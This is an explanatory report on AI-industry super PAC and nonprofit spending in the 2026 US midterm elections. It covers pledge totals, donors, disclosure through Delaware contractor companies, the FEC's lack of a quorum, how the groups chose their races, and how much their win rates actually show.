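The $275 million is the hardest to check because Bloomberg didn't list its parts. Three promises on record by then add up to exactly that amount. Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million, Public First had pledged $50 million, and the Innovation Council had announced $100 million, as Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) reported in March. But Leading the Future's claimed $140 million, Public First's $50 million, Anthropic's first $20 million, and the $65 million that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had set aside for state races also add up to $275 million. Because both sets match, the match is not good evidence for either. The first is the more natural list, but it leaves out Meta, and Bloomberg said its total included state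 races.

Some of the pledged money did not reach federal races. The Brockmans did not give the second $25 million they had pledged, and the Innovation Council could put its unspent $100 million into issue campaigns. The FEC's figures for candidates don't include spending on those campaigns.

Leading the Future, counting its nonprofits, claimed to have raised $125 million and to have $70 million in the bank, but the $125 million probably included pledges that hadn't been paid. If all of it had arrived, the group would already have spent $55 million. Its super PACs had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025 and still had $49.6 million, so they had spent only a little over $1 million. The affiliates outside the FEC filings would have had to spend nearly all the rest in about four months.

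The April figure supports the same conclusion. Leading the Future's filings show that it received another $25 million in February, but the announced total rose only from $125 million to just over $140 million. The earlier total probably included at least part of the February money. If it also included the Brockmans' second payment, the claim was $25 million too high, and nobody publicly corrected it until the autumn.

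Transfers between committees can inflate a total even when every filing is accurate. White's tracker at one point gave the network's "combined" receipts as $80.8 million, the sum of $75.1 million for the lead committee, $5.5 million for its Democratic arm, Think Big, and $250,000 for its Republican arm, American Mission. But $5 million of Think Big's money had come from the lead committee and was therefore counted twice. Counting it once gives $75.8 million, the figure Citation Needed had shown in July.

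The network's $75.8 million makes up most of the $107 million that AI-focused PACs had raised by August. The other $31 million or so went to Public First's super PACs and to smaller committees, though it may be a few million less if the tracker counted transfers twice there too. Advocacy groups reached much higher totals by including nonprofits and state-level money. Meta's $65 million and the roughly $60 million that Public First Action had raised by mid-June could account for nearly all the difference between $107 million and Tech Oversight Project's $237 million. The Campaign Legal Center's $180 million also includes gifts to nonprofits, among them money from Anthropic given on terms that legally barred its use for electing anyone.

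Much of what the super PACs raised didn't go to federal candidates either. Leading the Future's network spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races, about half of its receipts. Stan reported after the election that it had just over $20 million left, so about $18 million was neither spent on those races nor left over. At least $3 million went to a state committee in Florida, and an NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) found that the network had also funded a group supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor there. The filings also show payments for consultants, lawyers and insurance, but these came to only about $350,000 in the first three months of 2026, so such overhead can explain only a small part of the remainder.

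Leading the Future spent slightly less than half of the $79 million, and Public First spent at least $23.3 million. Smaller committees, including others that backed Bores, spent the rest. The total is 29% of the pledges Bloomberg had reported. It is the best single figure for what AI groups spent on congressional elections, because every dollar is tied to a candidate and a filing. It excludes state races and issue campaigns, which together may have cost as much again.

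### What counts as AI money

All these totals cover only groups that work mainly on AI policy. Some of their donors gave as much or more to other causes, and including those gifts would change the totals substantially.

Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given more than $115 million to federal politics by May 2026, according to Latin Times, citing The New York Times. Of that, $50 million went to the AI super PAC Leading the Future. The firm also invests in cryptocurrency companies, and White lists it among the top three donors to the crypto super PAC Fairshake, as in 2024. Both industries want lighter federal rules, but a senator who owes their seat to Fairshake is indebted to the crypto industry, not to AI developers. Counting the full $115 million as AI money would overstate the firm's contribution to the AI campaign by about $65 million.

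The Brockmans gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's main super PAC, in September 2025, the same month as their gift to Leading the Future. According to Field's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman Donates $25 Million to Pro-Trump Super PAC*, this was nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised over six months. It brought the Brockmans' giving for the cycle to at least $50 million, a total that is easy to confuse with the $50 million they had once promised Leading the Future.

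There is a fair case for including the MAGA Inc. gift. The couple had little political history, Brockman helps run one of the biggest AI companies, and Trump had the power to act on state AI laws. He signed the executive order against them three months after the gift. But Trump already wanted to override the states, and a company like OpenAI has many other reasons to want a president's goodwill, such as chip exports and government contracts. No public evidence connects the gift to the order.

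The case for counting Elon Musk is weaker. He owns an AI developer, xAI, through SpaceX, and had given $85 million by May. His super PAC, America PAC, was among the largest in the country. But he also makes rockets and cars, and his political spending has mostly gone to electing Republicans in general, so it would be odd to treat all of it as spending on the debate over AI safety plans.

Including Musk's $85 million, the Brockmans' gift to Trump and the remaining $65 million from Andreessen Horowitz would raise the total by about $175 million, which is more than all the AI-focused PACs had raised by August. A narrower definition would lower the total. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counted only gifts from corporations and found $60 million from technology and AI companies through March. That figure includes $50 million from Andreessen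 Horowitz, which gave as a company, but not the $25 million the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future as individuals, even though Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president.

A sensible total for judging what the groups achieved on AI policy includes money given to organizations that exist to shape AI rules, but not the same donors' gifts to a party, a president or the crypto industry. The broader totals are better suited to judging how much access owners of AI companies have to Washington.

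### How AI compared with other big money

In May, Andreessen Horowitz was the largest known donor of the cycle, at $115 million. George Soros, who supports Democrats, had disclosed $102.9 million, Musk $85 million, and the investor Jeff Yass, a major Republican donor, $81.8 million. But the firm's AI giving alone would have put it well behind all three.

Crypto money exceeded AI money by almost every measure. Citation Needed reported that by June, Fairshake and its sister committees had $204.3 million for the cycle, and Leading the Future's network had $75.8 million. Public Citizen counted $517 million in corporate gifts through March. AI and other technology companies gave about 12% of that, less than crypto companies ($189 million) but more than online betting companies ($46 million).

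Bloomberg's description of AI as one of the biggest financial forces in the elections was reasonable in June compared with other industries. AI was probably second to crypto. Its groups had spent $44.5 million on federal primaries, and Leading the Future alone still had more than $30 million. If the groups had spent the $275 million in pledges, their spending would have exceeded everything Fairshake had. The description was already generous compared with the parties' own fundraising, since MAGA Inc. had raised $342 million by the end of March, more than the AI industry had pledged.

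On 2 November, Citation Needed's *Top races influenced by crypto and AI industry super PAC money* ranked Leading the Future 13th among super PACs by spending, behind two crypto committees and one funded by betting companies. The two main party committees for Senate races were at the top. According to Molly White's election-day figures, crypto groups had spent $170.5 million on federal races, more than twice the AI total. About $64 million of that went to Ohio's Senate race, equal to about four-fifths of what the AI groups had spent on all House and Senate races.

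## The organisations the money passed through, and what they had to disclose

Each network had one committee for Democratic races and another for Republican races, and these committees bought nearly all the ads for or against federal candidates. Neither network's lead super PAC bought any. The spending figures below come from Citation Needed, which counted Leading the Future's spending through the election and Public First's through 22 October.

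| Organization | Role | Spent on federal races |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lead super PAC of the lighter-rules network | None directly |
| American Mission | Its Republican arm | $16.3 million |
| Think Big | Its Democratic arm | $18.7 million |
| Building the Future | Its super PAC for candidates who favor data centers | $2.5 million |
| Build American AI | Its nonprofit, which runs issue campaigns | – |
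| Public First Action | Parent nonprofit of the stricter-rules network | – |
| Public First PAC | Its lead super PAC | None directly |
| Defending Our Values | Its Republican arm | $7.4 million |
| Jobs and Democracy | Its Democratic arm | $16.0 million |

Zac Moffatt, a Republican strategist, and Josh Vlasto, a Democratic one, run Leading the Future. Moffatt founded the digital firm Targeted Victory and worked on Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign. Vlasto was press secretary to Senator Chuck Schumer and later chief of staff to New York governor Andrew Cuomo. He is also Think Big's treasurer. Nathan Leamer runs Build American AI. The co-founders of Public First Action lead two groups on the opposing side. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads Jobs and Democracy, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values.

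A network with one arm per party can tell each party's voters what they want to hear. In Utah, Think Big ran an online ad saying that Ben McAdams, a Democrat, had "fought back against MAGA." In Texas, the same network promoted Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior." *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) puts the two ads side by side. Each would have been less convincing if both had carried the same group's name. The split also lets a candidate accept help from a committee that has never helped the other party, even though the same few people paid for both arms.

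Some smaller groups worked outside the two networks. The Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC backed by technology workers, opposed Leading the Future. Innovation Council Action, the Sacks-backed nonprofit led by Trump's former deputy chief of staff Taylor Budowich, supports the administration's approach to AI. In New York, the super PAC DREAM NYC supported Alex Bores and had such close ties to his campaign that a watchdog group raised concerns about illegal coordination, according to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*.

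### From a donor to an advertisement

Marc Andreessen gave Leading the Future $12.5 million on 11 February 2026. Think Big spent about $2.5 million supporting two Democrats, Jesse Jackson Jr. and Melissa Bean, in the Illinois primary on 17 March. Some of Andreessen's money could have reached Illinois voters in five steps, each with its own disclosure rule.

1. Andreessen gives the dollar to Leading the Future. The super PAC must report his name, the date and the amount, but it files quarterly in an election year, so the February gift became public in mid-April, a month after Illinois voted.
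2. Leading the Future passes the dollar to Think Big. It sent each party arm $5 million in the first quarter, as Axios reported from the same April filing.
3. Think Big pays a company for advertising. This is the fastest disclosure in the chain. A super PAC must report independent expenditures within 48 hours once they reach $10,000 in a race, and within 24 hours in the last 20 days before the vote, when the threshold falls to $1,000. The report names the candidate, the company and the general purpose.
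4. The company pays the people who film the ad, buy the airtime or send the text messages. Nobody has to report these payments if the company is a genuine contractor.
5. The ad runs. It must state that Think Big paid for it and that no candidate authorized it. It doesn't have to name Leading the Future or Andreessen.

An Illinois voter could still have identified the main donors before the primary. The network's year-end reports, filed around the end of January, showed the gifts that Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the Brockmans had made in 2025. The voter would have had to look up Think Big, then its parent committee, then the parent's donors. Few people do that over a 30-second ad, but journalists had published the names by mid-February. The voter couldn't have learned from the filings that Andreessen and Horowitz had just doubled their giving.

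Some campaign costs, such as polling and research, take longer to appear because they aren't independent expenditures and go into a committee's regular reports instead. Think Big had recorded about $1.5 million of such costs by the end of March, including $600,000 for polling and another $600,000 in three payments for "texting services" on 27 February. One payment of $13,500 had no stated purpose, although the law requires one.

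The delays let a new committee spend first and name its donors after the vote. Super PACs had spent more than $48 million on 2026 congressional primaries without having to reveal their donors beforehand, over twice the amount at the same point in 2024, according to a Politico passage quoted in *Outside Groups Hide Their Sources of Funding* (Goddard, 2026). The same can happen in a general election. The last regular report before the November vote covered money received up to 14 October, and the next was due on 3 December. Building the Future began running ads in mid-October. Its links to Leading the Future gave voters a good idea of who was behind it, but they would not have had that information about an unconnected committee that started that late.

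### The two Delaware companies

Leading the Future's money can be traced through two super PACs, Think Big and American Mission, to two companies, but no further. By the end of April, Think Big had paid 96.8% of its total spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid about 95% of its total to Summit Ridge Media Group. All the money the two super PACs had spent on independent expenditures went through these companies. The figures come from a complaint that the Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, filed with the FEC on 5 May.

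Lantern and Summit Ridge both registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, 15 days after Think Big registered with the FEC. Both give Nevada mail centers as their addresses, Lantern in Sparks and Summit Ridge in Reno. The watchdog could find no website for either company. No federal committee other than Think Big had reported paying Lantern, yet within six months of its founding Lantern had supposedly provided polling, research, television and digital ads, direct mail, text messages and several kinds of consulting. Summit Ridge's two known clients were American Mission and American Mission Florida, a state committee that Leading the Future funds.

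The complaint covered about $10.6 million. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to The Intercept's analysis of FEC records, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That was most of the network's federal race spending to that point.

The Campaign Legal Center relies on 52 U.S.C. § 30104(b)(5)(A), which requires a political committee to name everyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. On a literal reading, the super PACs complied by naming Lantern and Summit Ridge. The dispute is over whether they also had to name the firms those companies paid.

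The starting point is advice the FEC gave Walter Mondale's presidential campaign in 1983. A campaign didn't have to list its media firm's subcontractors, the commission decided, and it gave three main reasons:

- The firm was separate from the campaign and shared no staff with it.
- The two sides had negotiated their contract at arm's length, as independent businesses do.
- The firm expected to have other clients.

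Lantern and Summit Ridge look weak on the third point, and the evidence on the other two is circumstantial. The Campaign Legal Center infers from the matching dates, addresses and client lists that people in the network helped create both companies, but it acknowledges that the public record doesn't show whether either has its own officers or employees.

The older cases it cites had stronger evidence. A campaign official had started the company that handled payments for Steve Stockman, a Texas congressional candidate. The only principal of a firm that worked for Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign also held a position in the campaign. Louisiana Senate candidate Woody Jenkins admitted paying a phone bank company through his media firm to hide the phone bank company's role, because it had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Nobody has publicly identified anyone who worked for both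 Leading the Future and one of the Delaware companies.

A more recent case favors the super PACs. The Campaign Legal Center (2022) accused Trump's campaign committees of hiding hundreds of millions of dollars in payments behind two affiliated firms. Three commissioners voted to dismiss, partly because they thought a committee had to name subcontractors only if the first company was "merely a conduit" for the money. The FEC dropped the case, and the Center sued. Under the commissioners' narrower test, the super PACs probably wouldn't have to name Lantern's subcontractors if Lantern chose and supervised them.

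The complaint only needs to justify an investigation at this stage, and the evidence seems more than enough for that, but it isn't enough to prove a violation. The complaint's figure of over $125 million for the network's funding counts Andreessen's and Horowitz's $50 million twice, but this error is unrelated to the payments to the Delaware companies.

Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment. Federal law keeps FEC enforcement cases confidential until they close, so any formal reply would not be public. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests two possible motives. The contractors may not have wanted people to know they worked for the AI industry, or they may have feared losing business from politicians who expect consultants to serve only one party. Both are plausible, and neither implies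 more than a wish to avoid commercial embarrassment.

Contractors' names matter more for enforcing the ban on coordination than for informing voters, most of whom wouldn't change their minds on learning which agency had made an ad. A consulting firm that works for both a candidate and a super PAC supporting that candidate can pass the campaign's plans to the super PAC. FEC rules treat a shared contractor as one possible sign of coordination, but outsiders can't check for the overlap when the contractor's name is missing from the reports.

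### Why the FEC couldn't act on the complaint

The FEC has six seats and needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. It fell to three on 30 April 2025, when Allen Dickerson resigned, according to the FEC's *Notice of Lack of Quorum* (2026). Another resignation in October left two. The commission therefore could not investigate when the complaint arrived, or at any other time during the 2026 primaries and general election.

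The FEC's staff kept publishing reports and asking committees about missing information, and the law stayed in force. Garrett (2025), writing for the Congressional Research Service, noted that the FEC could enforce the law once it had enough commissioners and that the Justice Department could still bring criminal cases. But a super PAC that expected any civil fine to come years after the election had little reason to change its practices during the campaign.

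A complainant can ask a court to rule that the FEC has taken too long, but suing didn't offer a quick solution. When Senate Majority PAC, which supports Democrats, filed such a lawsuit in 2026 over a separate complaint, the FEC responded with a notice saying that it had too few commissioners.

A Senate committee advanced two Republican nominees to the Federal Election Commission, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, in a party-line vote on 1 December (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). The full Senate was due to vote on 7 December. The nominees would bring the commission to four members, two from each party, but NOTUS noted that every ruling against a political committee would then have to be unanimous. Any one commissioner, Republican or Democrat, could therefore block an investigation of Leading the Future by adopting the view that ended the Trump case.

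They would also start with more than 300 pending cases, about a third of them close to the five-year limit for civil penalties (Greenwood 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*). The payments to Lantern and Summit Ridge began in December 2025, so the limit for the earliest ones runs until December 2030. The commission therefore has enough time to handle this complaint, but the complaint is less urgent than those about to expire.

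### The donors behind Public First

The main gap in Public First's disclosures is the original source of the money. Its super PACs file the same reports as Leading the Future's, but often list only Public First Action as the donor.

Voters could see even less early in the year. By mid-April the three super PACs had reported $3.48 million in election spending, but the only contribution in their FEC filings was $50,000 from the nonprofit, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Jobs and Democracy spent $1.6 million supporting Representative Valerie Foushee in North Carolina's 3 March primary, and voters could find almost nothing about the group's funding beforehand.

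Filings later that month showed that the nonprofit, Public First Action, had put at least $5.5 million into the super PACs, most of it between 17 and 24 February, in time for the first primaries. Six individuals had given to the super PACs directly. The largest of these donors, the Berkeley researcher Michael Cohen, told Transformer that the use of a nonprofit "seems pretty standard." Both parties use nonprofits this way, but at that point Public First Action was the only AI nonprofit sending money to super PACs.

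Leading the Future therefore told voters more about its donors than the network that campaigns for transparency in AI. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a general policy. A group can reasonably care more about reports on dangerous AI models than reports on campaign donors, because they serve different purposes. But for a voter judging an ad, knowing who paid for it is far more useful than knowing which agency produced it. So Public First's secrecy probably harmed voters more than Leading the Future's use of Delaware companies, although the law allows that secrecy and may forbid using the companies that way.

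Anthropic's staff gave about $3.15 million of the money held by the network's lead super PAC. Citation Needed calls the committee "funded chiefly by the AI company Anthropic," which is fair only if it means the company's staff.

### What a restricted gift can and cannot prevent

When Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift in February, it complained that "vast resources" had gone to political groups opposed to AI safeguards, but didn't mention any restriction on its own money. In April, after Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on election contributions by federal contractors, a spokesperson said it could not be used to influence federal elections. In July, Anthropic described a wider restriction, which applied to both of its gifts and also covered state and local elections.

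By then Public First had benefited for two months from the mistaken belief that a rich company was paying for its campaign. Transformer argued that this belief made the group look like a credible match for Leading the Future and may have attracted other donors. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the many news reports containing the same error.

The terms rule out ads telling people how to vote and transfers to the super PACs. But Public First Action can still pay for ads that praise a politician without mentioning an election. The nonprofit ran one saying that "New Jersey needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking people to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards." Tax rules don't necessarily treat such an ad as campaigning, even though it could easily improve a voter's opinion of Gottheimer as a candidate.

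The gifts freed other donors' money for elections only to the extent that the nonprofit would otherwise have spent that money on public education. Anthropic's first gift freed $20 million if the nonprofit had already planned to spend that much on public education, and nothing if it had planned to spend nothing. Outsiders haven't seen a budget showing what it had planned. In April a spokesperson for the group would not tell Transformer how much of its money it could use for elections.

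The gifts can also raise the amount that the nonprofit may legally spend on politics. Lawyers usually take the "primary activity" rule to mean campaigning must stay below half of total spending. Public First Action had raised at least $60 million from donors other than Anthropic by the end of June. If it spent only that $60 million, it could spend just under $30 million on politics. If it also spent Anthropic's $40 million on education, its total spending would reach $100 million and the limit would rise to just under $50 million, which would let it spend $20 million more of the other donors' money on elections.

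Public First Action probably didn't need that extra room in 2026, because its three super PACs had spent $23.3 million on federal races by late October, below even the lower limit. It more likely benefited from the freed money.

The ban on contributions from government contractors is a weak safeguard. The FEC fined one contractor, the Hamilton Company, $56,000 over a $300,000 gift to a super PAC in the 2020 elections, according to the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole*. The ban may also apply to the $100,000 Leading the Future received from the AI search company Perplexity, which Transformer describes as a government contractor. That money came through Perplex AI, a technically separate entity.

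Anthropic can hold Public First Action to the terms of its gifts, but the public has no way to check whether the group follows them. If the nonprofit's tax year is the calendar year, its return for 2026 is due in May 2027, six months after the election. The return should show the public how much the group spent on politics, but not who its donors were.

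## How the groups chose their races

Most of the candidates the AI groups backed were likely to win anyway and got a few hundred thousand dollars each. In a few contests the groups spent millions, either to change the result or to show other politicians what could happen to them. Crypto companies did the same in 2024. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* likens these big attacks to those of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC, which picks a few opponents and spends huge sums on their rivals.

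### Goodwill and examples

A sure winner will vote on AI bills and will know who helped, even though the groups' money won't change who sits in Congress. White thinks the groups back sure winners to buy or reward loyalty and to improve their own win rates.

Leading the Future appears to have rewarded Jessica Steinmann, a Texas Republican, for her position on AI. Her website promised to cut regulations so that the country would dominate China in AI, and the group spent about $511,000 on her primary. Its support for Yvette Clarke, a Democratic congresswoman from New York, is harder to explain as a reward. *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) notes that she had proposed new rules for AI systems used in housing, employment and credit. Leading the Future's Democratic arm still spent $289,695 supporting her, according to Transformer's *Think Big*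 (2026). Crypto companies had tried to win over critics by promising them funding, according to Citation Needed's *Frequently asked questions*, and the money for Clarke may have had a similar purpose.

In Oklahoma the two rival networks backed the same Senate candidate, Republican Kevin Hern. Transformer's *OK Senate* lists $808,341 for him from Public First's Republican arm and $473,518 from Leading the Future's. The networks disagreed about preemption, so they are unlikely to have both chosen him for his views on it. More likely, each wanted access to a future senator.

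The big sums work differently because they can also influence other politicians. The main example is the $8 million that Leading the Future spent against Alex Bores in Manhattan. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center told The Texas Tribune that after heavy spending by an industry, policymakers "may be afraid of making them angry by going against them." Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the same newspaper that the groups were funding people who already agreed with them. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," he said. His description fits most of the Texas candidates, but it doesn't fit Clarke or explain Hern's two sponsors.

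### Where the dollars went

White's election-day guide sorts 171 contests by how close they were, using ratings from the forecaster Cook Political Report for general elections and polls for primaries. Its figures combine crypto and AI money.

| Crypto and AI combined | Contests | Share of contests | Spent | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bets | 105 | 61% | $43.9 million | 18% |
| Likely winners | 20 | 12% | $25.0 million | 10% |
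| Competitive races | 44 | 26% | $179.9 million | 72% |
| Underdogs | 2 | 1% | $0.7 million | Under 1% |

More than two-thirds of this money came from crypto groups, and 26% of it went to Ohio's Senate race, where the spending was a crypto effort. The shares therefore don't show how AI money alone was distributed.

Spending by AI groups alone was similarly concentrated, but in primaries. Sledge found that the two main networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, mostly competitive ones, and that $21.3 million of that (42%) went to Bores's race. By late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races.

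Leading the Future spread its money thinly outside its biggest contests. Of the $37.6 million it spent on 50 races, 36% went to opposing Bores and supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, according to Citation Needed. Its spending averaged about $410,000 per race outside the eight largest.

Public First spent in fewer races than it planned. In July its leader, Brad Carson, said it would spend in 50 to 60 races by the end of the midterms, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). By 1 December, Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) together listed spending for or against only 16 candidates, and more than half the money was spent on Bores.

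### Why AI money seemed to favor Democrats

AI super PACs spent $50.2 million to help Democrats and $28.8 million to help Republicans, according to White's guide. The two networks' spending on the Manhattan primary accounts for almost all of the $21.4 million gap. Without that race, the totals would be $28.9 million for Democrats and $28.8 million for Republicans.

The label "helping Democrats" is also misleading for a primary. Money spent for Bores and money spent against him both count as helping Democrats, because his opponents were Democrats too. Spending by two opposing groups in one Manhattan district therefore made the whole industry appear to favor Democrats.

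Both networks leaned Republican outside the Manhattan primary. Leading the Future spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.6 million supporting Democrats. Public First had spent about $7.3 million for Republicans and $2.4 million for Democrats outside Manhattan by late October, according to Citation Needed. Smaller committees offset this by spending roughly $16 million to help Democrats and under $3 million to help Republicans. Some of that money also supported Bores, so AI spending would lean slightly Republican if the Manhattan primary were excluded.

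Republicans controlled both chambers of Congress while the groups spent most of this money, so a network that wanted a law passed soon had good reason to seek allies in the majority. Public First also needed some Republican members to resist their leaders' push for preemption.

### The appeal of open seats

Leading the Future often looked for open seats, where no incumbent was running, in safe districts. Texas had many in 2026 because several members were retiring and Republicans had redrawn the map. Later in the spring, the network pledged $1.5 million for candidates in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. Fox News described all three districts as reliably Republican, with primaries that outside money could decide.

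Primaries attract outside groups partly because fewer people vote in them. Suppose 60,000 people vote in a district's primary and 300,000 in its general election. A group with $600,000 can spend $10 per voter in the primary but only $2 in November, when it also has to compete for attention with both parties' advertising. Primary voters also can't use party labels to choose, since everyone on the ballot has the same one, and an ad may be the first thing they learn about a candidate.

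The winner of an open seat may hold it for decades. Michael McCaul had held his Texas seat since 2005. Leading the Future spent $747,550 helping Chris Gober win the Republican nomination to succeed him, according to Transformer's *TX House District 10 Primary*. If Gober served ten years, the group would have spent about $75,000 for each year of having a friendly member of Congress.

The plan has two weaknesses. The first is that new members have little power. Roberts warned that the effect on policy would depend on which party won the majority and which committees the newcomers joined. Democrats then took Congress, so any Republican newcomers will start in the minority. The second is that seats that look safe can become competitive. Montana's 1st District, one of the three that looked reliably Republican in the spring, was still too close to call the day after the election, according to *Crypto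 and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

### Texas, North Carolina and Illinois

The first large test came on 3 March in Texas and North Carolina, and Illinois followed two weeks later. The table shows what each candidate's AI sponsor spent, using FEC-based figures from Transformer, White and The Texas Tribune. The figures for Steinmann, Yarbrough and Sell date from the spring.

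| Candidate | Seat | Sponsor | Spent in support | Primary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Gober (R) | Texas 10 | Leading the Future | $748,000 | Won |
| Jessica Steinmann (R) | Texas 8 | Leading the Future | $511,000 | Won |
| Tom Sell (R) | Texas 19 | Leading the Future | $579,000 | Won after a runoff |
| Jace Yarbrough (R) | Texas 32 | Leading the Future | $130,000 | Won after a rival withdrew |
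| Laurie Buckhout (R) | North Carolina 1 | Leading the Future | $509,000 | Won |
| Valerie Foushee (D) | North Carolina 4 | Public First | $1.62 million | Won |
| Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | Illinois 2 | Leading the Future | $1.43 million | Lost |
| Melissa Bean (D) | Illinois 8 | Leading the Future | $1.14 million | Won |

Gober, an Austin attorney, had been the chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC. Leading the Future's Republican arm paid for nearly half of the advertising on his behalf, according to The Texas Tribune, so if outside money affected any of the Texas races, it may well have affected his. Steinmann had Trump's endorsement as well as the network's money, as Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) noted. It's hard to separate the effects of the two.

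In a February op-ed, Yarbrough had urged the country to invest in its own innovators and "own the future of AI." The Texas Tribune reported that he became the nominee without a runoff because the second-place finisher dropped out before the one scheduled for 26 May. Birnbaum and Allison, however, wrote that he won his runoff after Leading the Future spent $130,000 backing him. The money may still have helped him in March.

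The network waited before backing Sell, a businessman running for an open seat around Lubbock. It stayed out of the first round, in which he won 40% of the vote, more than double anyone else's share, and then spent $579,000 on him. Transformer (2026) lists the filings with dates of 9 and 11 March, within eight days of the first round. Sell must have won the runoff, because CNBC's July count lists Jackson as the only network-backed candidate to have lost. By waiting, Leading the Future missed the chance to help Sell when he most needed it but avoided most of the risk of backing a loser.

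Public First backed three Texans, Carlos De La Cruz, Alex Mealer and Colin Allred, and CNBC's count implies that they all won too. Allred, a Democrat, wanted a federal framework that left state rules in place, which was close to Public First's position. Mealer, a Republican, said she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and hoped to help enact Trump's AI framework, including its preemption of state rules. Public First eventually spent over $900,000 supporting her, although her stated position was nearer to Leading the Future's.

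In North Carolina, Buckhout won the nomination in a district that Republicans had redrawn in their favor, though she lost in November. Foushee, a sitting congresswoman, had a much closer primary, beating Nida Allam, a challenger backed by Senator Bernie Sanders, by just over 1,000 votes. The vote margin comes from a fundraising appeal, CND Salisbury's *We have a plan to expose the dark-money tricks upending our elections* (2026), which says AI spending "almost surely decided the race." Foushee would have lost if a little over 500 of her voters had switched to Allam, so $1.62 million of support could easily have made the difference, but so could almost any other help she received.

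Jackson's defeat in Illinois was Leading the Future's one clear failure of the spring. The network had supported him after he published an op-ed praising AI in January, but his 2013 guilty plea in a fraud scandal made him difficult to promote. Donna Miller, a Cook County commissioner, won the primary. Brown (2026) reported in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries* that Public First's Democratic arm had spent about $1 million against Jackson. This appears to be a mistake. Transformer's list for that committee has no spending on Jackson, and Citation Needed shows no spending by Public First's network against any Democrat.

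Robert Peters, a state senator who had introduced legislation to regulate AI, also lost that primary. He believed Leading the Future had targeted him for the legislation. If the network's real aim was to keep Peters out of Congress, it succeeded even though its candidate lost. Crypto groups can claim more credit for his defeat, since they spent more than $800,000 against him directly. Peters returned to the state senate and voted for the Illinois audit law in May.

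Bean, a former congresswoman, won her primary. Six of Leading the Future's seven candidates in the table won (86%). But Jackson, who lost, received 28% of the money, so only 72% went to winners.

### What the win rates are worth

By July both networks had excellent records. CNBC counted 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future. Twenty-five had won their primaries, Jackson had lost, and two hadn't faced voters yet, for a win rate of 96% in decided races. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and won 10 (91%), losing only Bores's. Yet two weeks earlier, Fortune (2026) had concluded that across 35 elections AI companies were "getting very little in return."

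A record like Leading the Future's can arise even if the money has no effect. Suppose the network backs 26 candidates, each with the same chance *p* of winning, and its money doesn't change that chance. The expected number of wins is then 26 × *p*. The chance of at least 25 wins is *p*²⁶ + 26 × (1 − *p*) × *p*²⁵, where the first term is the chance of 26 wins and the second is the chance of exactly one loss.

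| Each candidate's chance without AI money | Expected wins out of 26 | Chance of at least 25 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 13.0 | About 1 in 2.5 million |
| 80% | 20.8 | 2% |
| 90% | 23.4 | 25% |
| 95% | 24.7 | 62% |
| 98% | 25.5 | 91% |

If the candidates had started at even odds, 25 wins would be overwhelming evidence that the money worked. If they started at 95%, the same record is what a group would most likely get from useless ads. (The calculation treats the races as independent, which is reasonable for primaries in different states. It would be a bad assumption for a general election, where a national swing hits many candidates at once.)

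The real candidates look much closer to the bottom of the table than the top. Of the 16 Democrats Leading the Future supported over the whole cycle, 11 were sitting House members, and incumbents rarely lose primaries. Daniel Koh, an open-seat candidate in Massachusetts, got more than $700,000 from the network in a primary where he led by 15 to 20 points. According to White, neither AI network backed an underdog.

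Backing favorites also makes any effect of the money hard to detect. If 26 candidates each had a 90% chance of winning, spending that guaranteed every victory would add only 2.6 wins on average. Raising each candidate's chance to 95% would be impressive, but would add only 1.3. Luck alone typically moves the total by about 1.5 in either direction. So the record isn't evidence that the ads failed, either. Some of the 25 winners, such as Gober, came through crowded primaries and may well have needed the help.

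After the November election, a spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake claimed wins in 86 of 93 races, about 92%. White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake's network won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

Public First's record changes even more when measured by money instead of races won. The network won 91% of its races, but of the about $20 million it had spent by the end of June, between $13 million and $15 million, depending on the tracker, went to supporting Bores, its only candidate who lost.

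Applying the same test barely changes Leading the Future's primary record. About 6% of the more than $24 million it had spent by then went to Jackson. Its largest expense was the campaign against Bores, who lost. But his opponent, Micah Lasher, was already the favorite, so this result is also weak evidence of the money's effect.

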